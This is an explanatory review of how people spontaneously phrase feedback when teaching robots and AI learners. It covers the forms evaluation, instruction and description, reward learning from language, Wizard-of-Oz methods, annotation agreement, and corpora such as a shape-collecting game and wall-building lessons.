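# How People Spontaneously Phrase Feedback When Teaching Agents and Robots

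## What counts as teaching language, and why does its form matter to a machine?

People who teach a machine in ordinary words praise it, criticise it, give it orders and explain what they care about. Researchers in robotics and machine learning record this talk to find out how people teach without instructions, and to build machines that can infer from it what a user wants. For example, the owner of a household robot might want it to charge in the living room but find it charging in the kitchen. She might say "you should have gone to the living room", "that's no good" or "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen". *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses this robot and the two longer remarks to introduce a single method for learning from all such language.

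Another person would take much the same hint from any of these remarks, but a machine gets different evidence from each. "That's no good" leaves open what was wrong, which could have been the room, the hour or the noise. "You should have gone to the living room" gives a better choice but no reason for it. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" gives the reason, but the robot still has to find an acceptable room.

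### What a reward learner infers

A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour by how good it is for the teacher, the person giving the feedback. The learner (a robot, a program, in some experiments a second person) does not know the rule and has to infer it. The usual way to write it is

R = w · φ

where φ is a list of features, meaning properties of the behaviour that might matter, and w is a list of weights, one number per feature. The dot stands for multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. For the charging robot the features might be "battery full", "in the living room" and "in the kitchen", with weights of 8, 3 and −5. Charging in the kitchen then scores 8 − 5 = 3, and charging in the living room scores 8 + 3 = 11. The robot can observe the features for itself. What it lacks is the weights, and a system that estimates them from human feedback and then acts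 on the estimate is a reward learner.

Recent systems keep this form. In one experiment, *QuickLAP* (2025) scores a robot arm on seven features as it moves a block. The true weights include 25 for closeness to the target zone, 10 for staying clear of a green block, and 0 for keeping its height. The arm has to learn from remarks that range from "Avoid the obstacle" to "AHH!". *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same weighted sum to every moment of a movement and adds up the scores.

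Few people think human preferences are linear, but *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) gives two reasons for assuming they are. First, a weighted sum of features keeps the computation feasible, and people can read the weights. Second, anything nonlinear can go into the features, an argument from Ng and Russell's early work on inferring rewards. For example, if the owner minds the robot being in the kitchen only while she is cooking, the designer can add a feature for the robot being there while she cooks.

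The drawback is that the designer has to list the features beforehand. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) deals with the case where the list is wrong. When a user shouts "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" at a robot that has no feature for laptops, a language model adds one, widens it to electronics in general and drops features that no longer seem relevant. The system uses language only to decide which features matter, and learns how much they matter from demonstrations. Sumers and colleagues instead fix the list of features and use language to set the weights.

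### The three feedback forms and what they point at

Sumers and colleagues use a two-player game. The learner steers a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes without seeing what each is worth. The teacher can see the values, watches the learner play, and sends free-form chat messages after each round (an episode). Drawing on educational research about how human teachers give feedback, the researchers sort these messages into three forms.

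Evaluation says how good the learner's behaviour was ("good job"). Instruction, also called imperative feedback, names an action to take or one that the learner should have taken ("top left would have been better"), and is treated as a command given in retrospect. Description states a general fact about what is good or bad ("pink squares are valuable"). *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines description more broadly, allowing that any declarative statement about the task could count, including one about how the world works.

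The method splits each remark into a sentiment, a single number ζ for how positive or negative it is, and a set of target features f, the features that the sentiment is about. The learner then looks for weights that bring f · w close to ζ. The form of the remark settles what goes into f:

- For an evaluation, f counts the features of what the learner has just done.
- For an instruction, the learner first works out which actions the remark refers to, and f counts the features of those actions.
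- For a description, f marks the features that the remark names, whatever the learner did.

Sumers and colleagues then scale f so that its entries add up to 1, which gives every form the same weight.

An invented round shows the difference. The learner has collected two pink squares and one blue circle. It did not go to the top left corner, which held one pink square and three yellow triangles. All weights start at zero, and every remark has a sentiment of +6. Following Sumers and colleagues, each weight starts with a standard deviation of 5, and the sentiment has a noise variance of one half.

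| Remark | Share of f: pink square / blue circle / yellow triangle | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Good job" | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 6.9, 3.5, 0 |
| "Top left would have been better" | 1/4, 0, 3/4 | 2.3, 0, 7.0 |
| "Pink squares are good" | 1, 0, 0 | 5.9, 0, 0 |

"Good job" raises the weight of pink squares twice as much as the weight of blue circles, because the learner picked up twice as many pink squares. "Top left would have been better" raises the weight of yellow triangles three times as much as the weight of pink squares, and leaves the weight of blue circles unchanged. "Pink squares are good" changes only the weight of pink squares.

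The learner gives pink squares a slightly higher weight after "good job" than after "pink squares are good". After "good job", the three collected objects have to average about 6, so the pink-square weight rises to offset the blue circle's 3.5. But the learner is more certain after "pink squares are good", when the standard deviation on the pink-square weight falls from 5 to 0.7, compared with 2.4 after "good job".

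Suppose the learner mistakes "top left would have been better" for an evaluation. The word "better" yields a positive sentiment, but the learner credits it to the pink squares and the blue circle it has already collected. Faced with the same two corners again, it would score its old choice at 17.4 and the top left at 6.9, and so repeat the choice the teacher had corrected. With the correct reading, the old choice scores 4.7 and the top left 23.3. Misreading a description can do similar damage. If the learner has collected only yellow triangles and takes "pink squares are good" as praise, it raises the value of yellow triangles, when the teacher may have been trying to discourage it from collecting them.

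A rule like this one is a feedback model, a built-in assumption about how a teacher's preferences produce the feedback that the learner receives. The assumption is fairly strong, even when the learner gets the form right. The rule spreads praise over everything the learner did, whereas a real teacher may say "good job" because of the pink squares and in spite of the blue circle. Sumers and colleagues mention another possibility, that teachers respond to the preferences the behaviour seems to imply, so that "good job" would mean something like "you have got the idea". One learner built on their simpler version came close to human learners in live games, but the evidence comes from only one game with nine kinds of object.

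### Feedback on request and feedback in passing

Many systems avoid the problem of form by asking for only one form of feedback. They give the teacher a button for reward and punishment, accept only commands, or show two attempts and ask which is better. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and noted that the choice between two attempts has become so common that people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean just that. Because these systems allow only one form, they never have to identify which form they have received, but their records also cannot show which form people would have chosen.

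Naturally occurring feedback is feedback people give without being asked and in their own words. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, look for it in chatbot conversation logs, where a user writes "that's wrong" just to get on with the task. The feedback in the collecting game fits this definition less well because the experimenters recruited and paid people to teach. But they let the teachers choose their own words, and they describe their method as eliciting language, whereas earlier work solicited it. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compare a robot's attempts on request but describe their criteria in their own words.

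When people give feedback only in passing, their silence is hard to interpret. A user who goes on to the next question may be satisfied or may have given up. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore count only explicit cues, including thanks, corrections and repeated questions. Their count measures how often people voice a judgement, which may be much less often than they form one.

### Hidden operators

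When researchers record people speaking freely to a robot, the robot has to respond sensibly to whatever they say. Because this is difficult, researchers often run a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe is autonomous. Participants can still guess that a researcher is in control, as they did in the pilot tests for *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023), even after the team covered the sound of the keys with random clicks. The team then built a silent rubber remote control that the researcher kept in a pocket, and no later participant suspected anything.

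The wizard is also a source of error. Riek reviewed 54 such experiments with robots from 2001 to 2011. The wizard handled speech or other verbal processing in 72.2% of them, but only 3.7% reported measuring the wizard's mistakes. What people say to the robot in these studies is also partly a response to the wizard's equipment. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Torubarova, Miniota and Pereira (2026) had five wizards run a talking robot head through three interfaces, in 75 conversations. Silences were longest when the wizard had only video and a speech recogniser's transcript and answered mostly with pre-written lines. The conversation flowed best when the wizard spoke freely through a virtual-reality headset.

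In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) told 42 participants to expect a "trainee robot", then had a professional actor in mirrored sunglasses play it in plain view. This gives the experimenters close control over the errors, but the learner plainly looks human.

### From utterances to counts

A statement such as "teachers mostly evaluate" depends on several decisions researchers make after recording. They have to divide the talk into units; Sumers and colleagues, for instance, split every message at its punctuation marks. They also need a coding scheme, a list of labels with rules for applying them, and the rules have to cover remarks that do two things at once, such as "nice, but pink is better". *FLUID* (2026) ranks its thirteen labels for instructors by priority, so a correction that also expresses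 approval counts only as a correction, and the praise is left out of the totals. *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice* (2026) treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, which records both functions but lets the percentages add up to more than 100.

To check that the labels are more than one person's opinion, two annotators label the same material independently. Their raw rate of agreement flatters them, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

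κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two annotators label 100 utterances as either statements or requests for information, and agree on 70. One annotator labels 30% as statements and the other 40%, so they would agree on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 54% by chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which gives 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35. The correction matters most when one label dominates. If both annotators label 95% of utterances as statements, chance agreement is 90.5%, so annotators who agree 90% of the time agree less often than chance predicts. The same problem arises with any form of feedback that teachers rarely use.

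There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable kappa. Artstein and Poesio report a convention that treats 0.8 as good and 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions, but they call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art". McHugh, writing for medical researchers, would put little confidence in anything below 0.60. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reached 0.65 on whether a user's message contained feedback at all, which is above McHugh's threshold but below 0.67. Even a high kappa would not prove that an annotation scheme is right, since two annotators can make the same mistake.

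Large collections need an automatic classifier, and researchers usually report its quality as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Sumers and colleagues trained theirs on 685 hand-labelled utterances and reached 0.86. For *DigitalCoach*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded experts coaching novices in software. Three people labelled 200 of the 22,752 utterances, and the language model GPT-5.4 labelled the whole set. It scored 0.85 on the type of utterance and 0.83 on the coaching method.

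How common a form of feedback appears to be also depends on what is counted. Imagine a teacher who says "good job" once in each of eight episodes and gives five descriptions in each of two others. Evaluation occurs in 80% of the episodes but makes up only 44% of the utterances, so it is the more common form by one count and the less common by the other. Sumers and colleagues count episodes, and their figures of 63% for evaluation, 34% for description and 6% for instruction overlap because an episode can contain more than one form. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback in 77 conversations, which is 35% of the 223 they kept after filtering, or 26% of the 300 they started from. In the laundry study, statements make up 41.3% of 7,729 instances of speech, but that total includes 1,506 by the actor and 423 by the researcher in the room, so the figure is not the share of statements in what the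 participants said.

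## How often do people evaluate, instruct or describe when they may say anything?

The collecting game gives the most direct count of what people say when they can phrase feedback however they like. Teachers gave evaluations in 63% of episodes, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%. These figures come from a single corpus and depend on the rules of the game as well as the teachers' habits.

Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in 104 pairs. Each person earned $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $1.00 that rose with the learner's score, so teachers had a reason to help. After a practice level, each pair played ten episodes, each on a new level with five objects in every corner. The learner had eight seconds to steer the robot, enough to reach one corner and pick up some or all of the objects there, so there were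 124 possible sets of objects to collect per level. The teacher then had unlimited time to write.

Objects were worth between −10 and 10 points, and only the teacher saw the values. Colour determined the sign of a value and shape determined its magnitude, so for one teacher pink squares might be worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. The three colours could be assigned to their roles in six ways, and so could the three shapes, which gave 36 reward functions. Each teacher got one. The positions and values of the objects on a given level were the same for everyone, so all pairs faced the same choices, but teachers with different reward functions needed different words to explain them.

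Teachers gave evaluations such as "Keep it up excellent" and "Not a good move", instructions such as "Top left would have been better", and descriptions such as "The light-blue squares are high valued" and "I think Yellow is bad". The last example is tentative, even though the teacher could see the values. Teachers described more at the start and evaluated more once the learner was scoring well, so a longer game would probably have raised the share of evaluation.

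### How much mixing there was

The three percentages add up to 103 because an episode can count towards more than one form. If the classifier found at least one form in every episode, only about 3% of episodes contained two. That share could be higher only if some episodes contained no recognisable form. For example, if 10% of episodes had none, about 13% would have had two.

The method also misses some mixed feedback because each stretch of text between punctuation marks got only one label. A teacher who typed "good try but squares are worth more" without a comma would add to only one total. Whether an episode can have more than one label matters less here. If only 3% of episodes were mixed, a rule like the one in *FLUID*, where a correction outranks approval, would lower evaluation from 63% to about 60%.

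Later work tends to cite this corpus without recounting it. The survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) reports that human teaching "typically involves a mix of all three categories". That is true of the corpus as a whole but doubtful for individual teachers. Instruction appeared in about 62 episodes, so at most about 62 of the 104 teachers used it, and fewer if some used it more than once. If every episode had the same 6% chance of containing an instruction, about 46% of teachers would have given at least one in their ten episodes. The typical teacher in this game may well have used only evaluation and description.

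### Errors in the labels

Sumers and colleagues labelled the forms in the main corpus with a simple statistical classifier that uses single words and word pairs, trained on 685 utterances from pilot games. Its F1 score of .86 is weighted by how common each form is, so it is a poor measure of how well the classifier detects a rare form. If instructions made up 6% of the pilot utterances, a classifier that missed every one could still reach .86 by scoring about .915 on the other two forms.

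Even so, labelling errors probably did not change the ranking. If instruction and description were really equally common, at 20% each, the classifier would have had to mistake 70% of the instructions for descriptions to produce the observed 6% and 34%. Those mistakes alone would lower the weighted F1 to about .84, so they fit the reported .86 only if instructions were rarer in the pilot games than in the main ones.

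Smaller errors could make the 6% figure too low or too high. A classifier that caught 70% of instructions and mislabelled 1% of everything else as instruction would give 6% when the true figure was about 7%. If it mislabelled 3% of everything else instead, the true figure would be about 4.5%.

The definition of instruction could matter more than these errors. Sumers and colleagues illustrate a mixed message with "pink is good, but go for the squares next time!" The second half is grammatically an order, but it names a feature rather than a particular place, and "squares are good" could give a learner the same information. Sumers and colleagues report that all the instructions in their experiment referred to a cluster of objects, as "top left" does. Either no teacher wrote anything like "go for the squares", which seems unlikely, or such orders were counted as descriptions.

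There is a case for counting commands about features, such as "go for the squares", as descriptions. Metz and colleagues call descriptive feedback "a weakly defined term in the literature" and tie it to features, whereas the other kinds of feedback mostly concern particular instances of behaviour. A researcher who classified the same messages by grammar would find more instruction and less description. The size of the difference is unknown because the published figures do not separate commands about features from other descriptions.

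### What the rules of the game encourage

Sumers and colleagues attribute the low figure for instruction to the task, in which the best path is harder to put into words than the best colour. The timing also discouraged instruction, because teachers could write only after the learner had moved, too late for it to follow directions. The next level had different objects in its corners, so to use "top left would have been better", the learner had to recall what had been in the top left and work out why it was better, whereas a remark about pink squares held for all ten levels. Instruction should be much more common than 6% in tasks where people can speak during the action or where the same situation recurs.

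The effect of the visible score is harder to assess. Both players saw the score and the running bonus while the teacher was writing, because the researchers found that this encouraged people to take part. A learner who can see the score hardly needs to hear "good job", which should make evaluation less common. But a high score also gives teachers a reason to congratulate the learner. Seeing the score also helps the learner improve, and teachers evaluate more when the learner does well. Evaluation was still the most common form, so the score cannot have made it seem pointless to most teachers. On balance, the visible score may have raised the 63%, but only a version of the game with a hidden score could show whether it did.

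Teachers may also have had to write something in every round. The 104 pairs produced 1,040 messages, exactly one per round, counting everything a teacher sent in a round as one message. In an earlier version of the game, described in *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) required teachers to send at least one message before moving on, and excluded one who sent only blanks. If the later game kept this rule, a teacher with nothing to add would still have had to type something, and "good job" takes the least effort. This would inflate the share of evaluative messages, especially praise. In chatbot logs, where no one has to comment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found only 9 positive cases among 101 instances of feedback.

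### Messages that fit the scheme badly

Teachers often named an action or a feature without saying whether it was good or bad, as in "top left" or "pink circles". Sumers and colleagues assume such phrases are positive, so that "pink circles" means "pink circles are good", and they build this assumption into one of their artificial learners. This is a sensible guess because a teacher who wants the learner to score will usually start with what to collect. But it can also be unclear whether the teacher is giving an instruction or an evaluation. "Top left" could recommend a corner that the learner missed or comment on the corner where the learner had just been.

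Negative descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad" were rare. Sumers and colleagues give no figure, but they mention such descriptions because a neural network trained on the corpus handled them wrongly. Teachers may have seldom used them because a learner with only eight seconds to act gains more from knowing what to collect than what to avoid.

Some messages were not teaching. Some teachers expressed frustration when learners ignored them, while others misunderstood the task or wrote irrelevant things. Sumers and colleagues kept these messages in the corpus because people do talk this way. However, their scheme has three forms and no "other" category, so an irrelevant message was either left uncounted or added to one of the three totals. A complaint that the learner is not listening would most naturally count as a negative evaluation, although it concerns the learner's attention, not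 the objects it collected. Removing such messages would therefore probably lower the figure for evaluation slightly.

### When the teacher cannot see the features

The 34% for description depends on teachers being able to see and name what makes the objects different. In the earlier version of the game, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths took that ability away from some of them. In 42 pairs the teacher saw colours, shapes and values. In another 39 pairs the teacher saw only the values and the layout, while the learner still saw colours and shapes. The two groups of teachers used very different words:

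| Share of all words in the chat | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes ("circle") | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Colours ("pink") | 13.0% | 1.7% |
| Places and order ("bottom", "first") | 5.3% | 19.2% |
| Numbers | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Teachers who saw only values wrote messages like "top left corner is the best" or "first one was -7, the others were small amounts 2,1,1". The second message evaluates the learner's behaviour, but it gives an exact value for each object, so a learner that applied a single sentiment to the whole round would lose most of that information. Pairs with these teachers averaged 59 points, no better than people who played alone, while pairs with a fully informed teacher averaged 100.

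These word counts can't be converted into shares of evaluation, instruction and description, but they allow a rough check on the 63% figure for evaluation. The fully informed teachers used the word "good" 102 times in roughly 400 rounds, so it appeared in at most about a quarter of them. That is well below 63%, but the comparison is weak because people also praise with words like "great" and "nice", and some uses of "good" will have described objects.

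*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) confirmed in a larger pair of experiments that what teachers can see affects what they say. Each object had a colour, a shape and a solid or hollow fill, and was worth either +1 or −1. Teachers who saw these features mostly stated rules, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Those who saw only values used phrases like "first 3 positive", and they wrote more but taught less effectively. One of them listed the value of every object in every round. Several others either misunderstood what the learner could see or offered encouragement instead of teaching, which suggests that some people turn to praise when they cannot explain. The owner of a household robot could easily be in a similar position, since the robot may rely on features that she cannot see or name.

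### Games that leave little to evaluate

Two other corpora of free language between people show how far the proportions can move when the speaker has a different job.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) paired Mechanical Turk workers as a customer and a booking assistant in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. Only the customer knew their own preferences over eight features of flights, and they began by describing which of three flights to book. In each of the next five rounds, the assistant could guess the flight or ask for another description, and the pair earned more if the assistant guessed correctly without asking. The corpus contains 2,568 utterances from 813 games, about three per game.

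Because customers describe a flight before the assistant books it, they have little to praise or criticise. They instruct or describe instead, and often do both at once. A customer who says "One stop that is short" is telling the assistant which flight to book and also revealing something about their taste. "I like the flight that is $64" is phrased as a preference but only identifies one flight. Lin and colleagues do not count how often each form occurs, and they say that many utterances are neither purely instruction nor purely description.

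Their computer models measure the blend indirectly. The models had to predict the customer's favourite in new sets of three flights. A model that used each utterance only to identify the requested flight was right 52.8% of the time, one that used it only as a statement of preference was right 57.8% of the time, and one that did both was right 59.1% of the time. So the utterances carried both kinds of information, though adding the first kind to the second improved accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. If many remarks in the collecting game were blended in this way, its separate totals for instruction and description would be less meaningful than they look.

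Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, removed evaluation in a different way. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple video games, with two lives per game, and after each game wrote a message to the next person in the chain, who would play the same game. Part of the writer's pay depended on how well that person did. Writers never saw the next person play, so they had no behaviour to judge.

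GPT-3, a language model, sorted the 3,994 sentences in the 800 messages. On 200 sentences that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 78.5% of the time. Most of the sentences either described how the game works ("yellow squares can be reverted") or told the reader what to do ("Push all the blocks into each other"), in roughly equal shares. By the collecting game's categories, instruction therefore made up near half of this advice, compared with 6% of episodes in that game. One figure counts sentences and the other counts episodes, and each writer edited the previous person's text, so the sentences are not independent choices. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain. A simple explanation is that the next player would meet the same levels, so an instruction would still be useful.

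The rest of the advice would count as description only if description includes facts about how the world works. Tessler and colleagues found that the vast majority of sentences did not mention what wins or loses the game. Those that did mentioned losing more often than winning, whereas teachers in the collecting game rarely described what was bad. Players of these video games had only two lives and could lose one by making a mistake. Negative statements also appear in the flight corpus, where one customer asked for "anything but american". They therefore seem to have been rare in the collecting game because of the game itself, which makes their rarity a poor basis for assuming that people generally teach by naming what they like.

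No later corpus appears to report the proportions of evaluation, instruction and description when people teach live by free chat. For the open-ended robot tasks in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, annotators had to enter their criteria before they could submit any judgement, so description was the only form they could write.

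## What do people say when they teach a robot a task or a concept?

The learner in the collecting game could already steer and pick things up, and needed to learn only the values of the objects. Many learners need to be taught more basic things first. Someone who wants a robot to build a wall has to teach it what a wall is and how to place the blocks before it matters which walls she prefers. People give orders constantly in lessons like this, whereas instruction appeared in only 6% of episodes of the collecting game. They also name things, define words and test the learner. It is less clear whether they evaluate the learner less than people did in the game.

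### Building walls and hiding treasure

In 2009 the University of Arizona recorded such lessons for Bootstrapped Learning, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA on software that people can teach without programming it. In an earlier study for the programme, teachers noticed how little the software understood and resorted to something close to programming. Morrison, Fasel and Cohen (2010) avoided this in *Fall 2009 Human-Instructable Computing Wizard of OZ Studies* by having one participant play the student while another, who believed the student was a machine, taught it.

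In the first task, six pairs moved characters around a simulated world and typed to each other. The teacher had to get the student to build a wall of red blocks with a long blue block on top, hide behind it, and understand the idea of "line of sight". Morrison and colleagues print the conversations without coding them, but most messages are easy to classify. In the session of 28 September, the teacher sent 44 messages. About 22 are instructions ("put another red box next to it"), 16 are statements, five are praise, and one is a "yes" answering a question. Another coder would classify a few of these differently, since a message like "the line should go from my left to my right" is partly a statement and partly an instruction.

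Only three of the 16 statements give a rule, such as "the blue box must go on top of the red boxes". The other 13 point out something in the scene, such as "the tree is blocked", so that the student can connect the words "line of sight" with what it sees. These 13 don't say what is good or bad, so they are not descriptions in the sense used for the collecting game. They would be useless to a reward learner, but they are central to this lesson.

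Praise makes up about a tenth of the teacher's messages in each of the three sessions where the student could read everything. In the other three, software scrambled every word outside a short list that included "yes", "no" and "good", so "wall" might reach the student as "bilg". In one of these sessions, these three words account for about a third of the teacher's first 47 messages. Some answer questions such as "this one?", but others seem to steer the student as in a game of hot and cold. So people will teach a skill by evaluation if their orders do not get through.

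The second task used a real robot called Charlie, a small wheeled machine with a gripper and a sensor arm. Charlie had to find the one purple block whose hidden tag read "2" and turn it over. One teacher sent about 130 messages in 45 minutes. About 25 of them were "stop", and only one ("sweet") was praise. This teacher also stated rules, at least one of which was wrong. "If the block is purple it is treasure" ignores the tag, and the teacher took eight minutes to replace it with a rule about the numbers, so a learner that trusted every general statement would have held a false belief until then.

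Another teacher had the same task, and Charlie used the same stock replies, but this teacher praised it at least eight times in about 20 minutes ("awesome", "woot!"). The teacher also gave reasons, explaining that Charlie should look for treasure "because you're a pirate". With so few sessions, such large differences between people could easily hide an effect of the task.

*Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues, 2011) analysed the six wall-building sessions and five with Charlie. Teachers closely mixed steps, definitions and feedback, and rarely marked where a procedure began or ended. They also switched between "block", "box" and "cube" for the same object. Some corrections contained a rule, such as "the blocks need to be on the ground". In two of Charlie's sessions the hidden student could not reply, and those teachers walked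 the robot through the task and only occasionally stated a condition. When Charlie could answer with stock phrases, teachers asked more questions and ran small tests. Teachers therefore gave some of the bare commands in these transcripts because the robot said little.

### Teaching a drone with labels and faces

Kaochar and colleagues then built an interface that separated the ways of teaching, and asked 12 people to train a simulated drone to find cargo boats and measure their radiation. Teachers could demonstrate a procedure by giving a series of commands and grouping them, teach a concept by labelling boats on a map, or evaluate the drone with one to three happy or frowning faces. A hidden person again played the student. Because teachers evaluated with faces instead of words, the study shows when people want to evaluate but not how they would phrase it.

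Teachers used the faces least, and gave most of them in the last phase of the lesson: 7.5% came in the first phase, 30% in the second and 62.5% in the third. Demonstration stayed level, and labelling probably did too. The printed percentages for labelling add up to 110, but they add up to exactly 100 if the middle figure, 38.81, is a misprint for 28.81. Kaochar and colleagues give no totals, but the smallest whole numbers that fit their percentages are 167 demonstration commands, 59 labels and 40 faces. If those are the real totals, faces made up about 15% of the commands, or roughly three per teacher in half an hour.

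Kaochar and colleagues conclude that evaluation is most useful for fine-tuning behaviour the student has learned in other ways. This makes sense, because the drone had done nothing of its own to judge at the start. But if there were only about 40 faces, two or three enthusiastic teachers could have produced the whole rise. Some of the late faces may also have been a polite way to end the session.

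The teachers also differed in method. Two only demonstrated, and some relied on labelled examples alone. *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues, 2011), a larger study with the interface, had 44 participants and again found very different styles. It groups them by the kinds of interaction teachers used, when they tested the robot and how they organised their lessons. *Challenges to decoding the intention behind natural instruction* (Torres Peralta, Kaochar and colleagues, 2011) also reports on 44 untrained teachers, who often left instructions implicit and mixed tests, feedback and new material together. This caused difficulties for a first attempt to interpret the lessons automatically.

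### What teachers are trying to do

Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021), in *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, sorted remarks by purpose, whereas the three feedback forms sort them by content. Ten people taught a simulated robot to build a wall of one colour and a wall of several colours, speaking freely and moving blocks with a mouse. They knew that a researcher was playing the robot, and had been asked to use simple sentences and wait for each reply. They gave 493 instructions, which here means everything they addressed to the robot.

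| Intention | Example |
|---|---|
| Inform by example | "All these objects are cylinders" |
| Inform by definition | "A wall is a line made up of multiple rectangles" |
| Inform by both | "this is another color which is blue" |
| Expand past knowledge | "This is not a blue wall", after scattering the blocks of one |
| Test the robot | "Is this a wall?" |
| Correct its knowledge | "The green cone is left of the green cube", after the robot did not know "left of" |
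| Revise an instruction | "Cancel that" |

The same words can serve several of these purposes. "This is a wall" informs a robot that has never heard of walls, expands the knowledge of one that has seen a single example, and corrects one that has just failed to recognise a wall. A classifier given only the sentence cannot tell which purpose it serves.

Tests are a particular problem for a reward learner. Several teachers ended a lesson by telling the robot to build a wall, just to see whether it could. A learner that treats orders as evidence of what the teacher values would conclude that the teacher wanted a wall there and then, although any wall would have shown the teacher what the robot had learned.

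Ramaraj and colleagues call testing "evaluate" and have no category for praise. When one teacher said "Good job" after the robot completed a wall, the researchers interpreted it as telling the robot that its belief was correct. This is a reasonable reading, but it means we cannot tell from their counts how often these teachers praised or criticised.

The lessons ranged from 46 to 223 turns. One teacher began with colours and shapes, tested the robot on them, and worked up to walls. Another built a wall straight away while narrating the steps. Relatively few teachers corrected the robot or revised what they had said, and one of them did much of the revising. Because the teachers differed so much, a system tuned to their average would suit hardly any of them.

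### What teachers leave out

All these teachers assumed that the robot would fill in some gaps itself. *Issues in Human/Robot Task Structuring and Teaching* (Saunders, Otero and Nehaniv, 2007) shows that a lot can go wrong as a result, even in a tiny task. Four people taught a robot to keep its gripper arm up unless a light shone on it. They did this by moving the arm through the right actions. All four taught the robot to lower the arm when the light came on and raise it when the light went off, but none taught it to leave the arm where it was while nothing changed.

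When the light came on, the robot repeatedly lowered its arm and immediately raised it again. It worked by finding the taught situation most similar to the current one, and nobody had taught it what to do with the arm down and the light on. A person would have understood "lower your arm" as "lower it and keep it down". The four teachers expected the same of the robot, so its behaviour surprised them.

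Saunders and colleagues saw similar gaps when people showed a robot how to lay a table. One person told it to "Put the knife on the right hand side of the plate". Another began with "Put the plate here" but soon said only "And then the fork...", leaving the robot to work out the position from what it saw. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) starts from the same difficulty, that natural language is too imprecise to convey everything a person wants from a robot.

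The obvious remedy is for the robot to say when it doesn't understand. Alissandrakis and Miyake (2009), in *Human to Robot Demonstrations of Routine Home Tasks*, tested how teachers respond. Eleven Japanese students each taught a humanoid robot to lay a table with four items, once in Japanese style and once in Western style. After the second item, the robot always said "Sorry, I don't understand", whatever the student had done.

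Every student tried again, but most did not change much. Seven thought they had made a mistake such as speaking too quietly or holding the object out of view, and more or less repeated themselves, louder and more clearly. Students who had given positions relative to something else often added detail, as when "I place it on the right" became "I place it on the right of Wakamaru", the robot's name. One was instead less specific the second time, replacing "on the right from your view" with "on this side". Students switched between a plain "here" or "center" and a position relative to something else in only three of the 22 lessons.

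If the robot says only "I don't understand", it gets little new information, because the teacher has to guess what was unclear. Alissandrakis and Miyake suggest that the robot should act out what it has understood so far, so that the teacher can see the mistake. If a teacher repeats something because the robot asked, a learner that treats every remark as new evidence would also count the same preference twice.

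### How people choose examples

Teachers also convey a lot by what they show. In *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Cakmak (2009) had 14 people help Junior, a ten-inch robot torso, learn what happens when it pokes or grasps five objects. The teachers had no way to give the robot verbal feedback, and taught by choosing objects and placing them in front of it. Thomaz and Cakmak compared the teachers' choices with 756 systematic trials that covered the possible positions at quarter-inch steps, and made six observations.

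People's examples had a better balance of successes and failures than the systematic set, in which the action often had no effect. They gave more examples of objects that could do more things. They began with easy cases, and 86% placed their first object within Junior's reach. They stayed with one object at a time, usually until something worked, and 85% of these runs ended in a success, whereas 70% of all examples were successes. They also brought out rare effects. One teacher discovered that Junior would drop a ball into a box, which a systematic search would have shown in about five of 67,000 trials. Although told to wait, people often took the object away as soon as the outcome was clear, which revealed the part of the action they thought mattered.

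Most of the teachers said they had no strategy, but software trained on their examples predicted rolling and opening better than software trained on the systematic set. However, 29% of teachers never showed Junior that poking could tip an object over, because they had not noticed it themselves. Teachers also select what they show, so a learner that treated their examples as a random sample would overestimate how often its actions succeed. The teachers in the collecting game were similarly selective and mostly named what was worth collecting.

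Not everyone starts with easy cases. Khan, Mutlu and Zhu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked people to teach a robot a concept that includes everything on one side of a single cut-off point and nothing on the other. The participants used three distinct strategies, only one of which fits the principle of moving from easy examples to hard ones.

### Does the kind of lesson change the mix?

The wall-building session contains far more instruction than the collecting game, but the difference in evaluation may come from the way of counting. Praise makes up 11% of the teacher's messages in the session of 28 September, while evaluation appears in 63% of the game's episodes. If the 44 messages are instead grouped into four blocks of ten and one of four, praise appears in four of the five blocks (80%), instruction also in four, and statements in all five. Instruction is therefore common by either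 count, while evaluation is rare only when counted by message.

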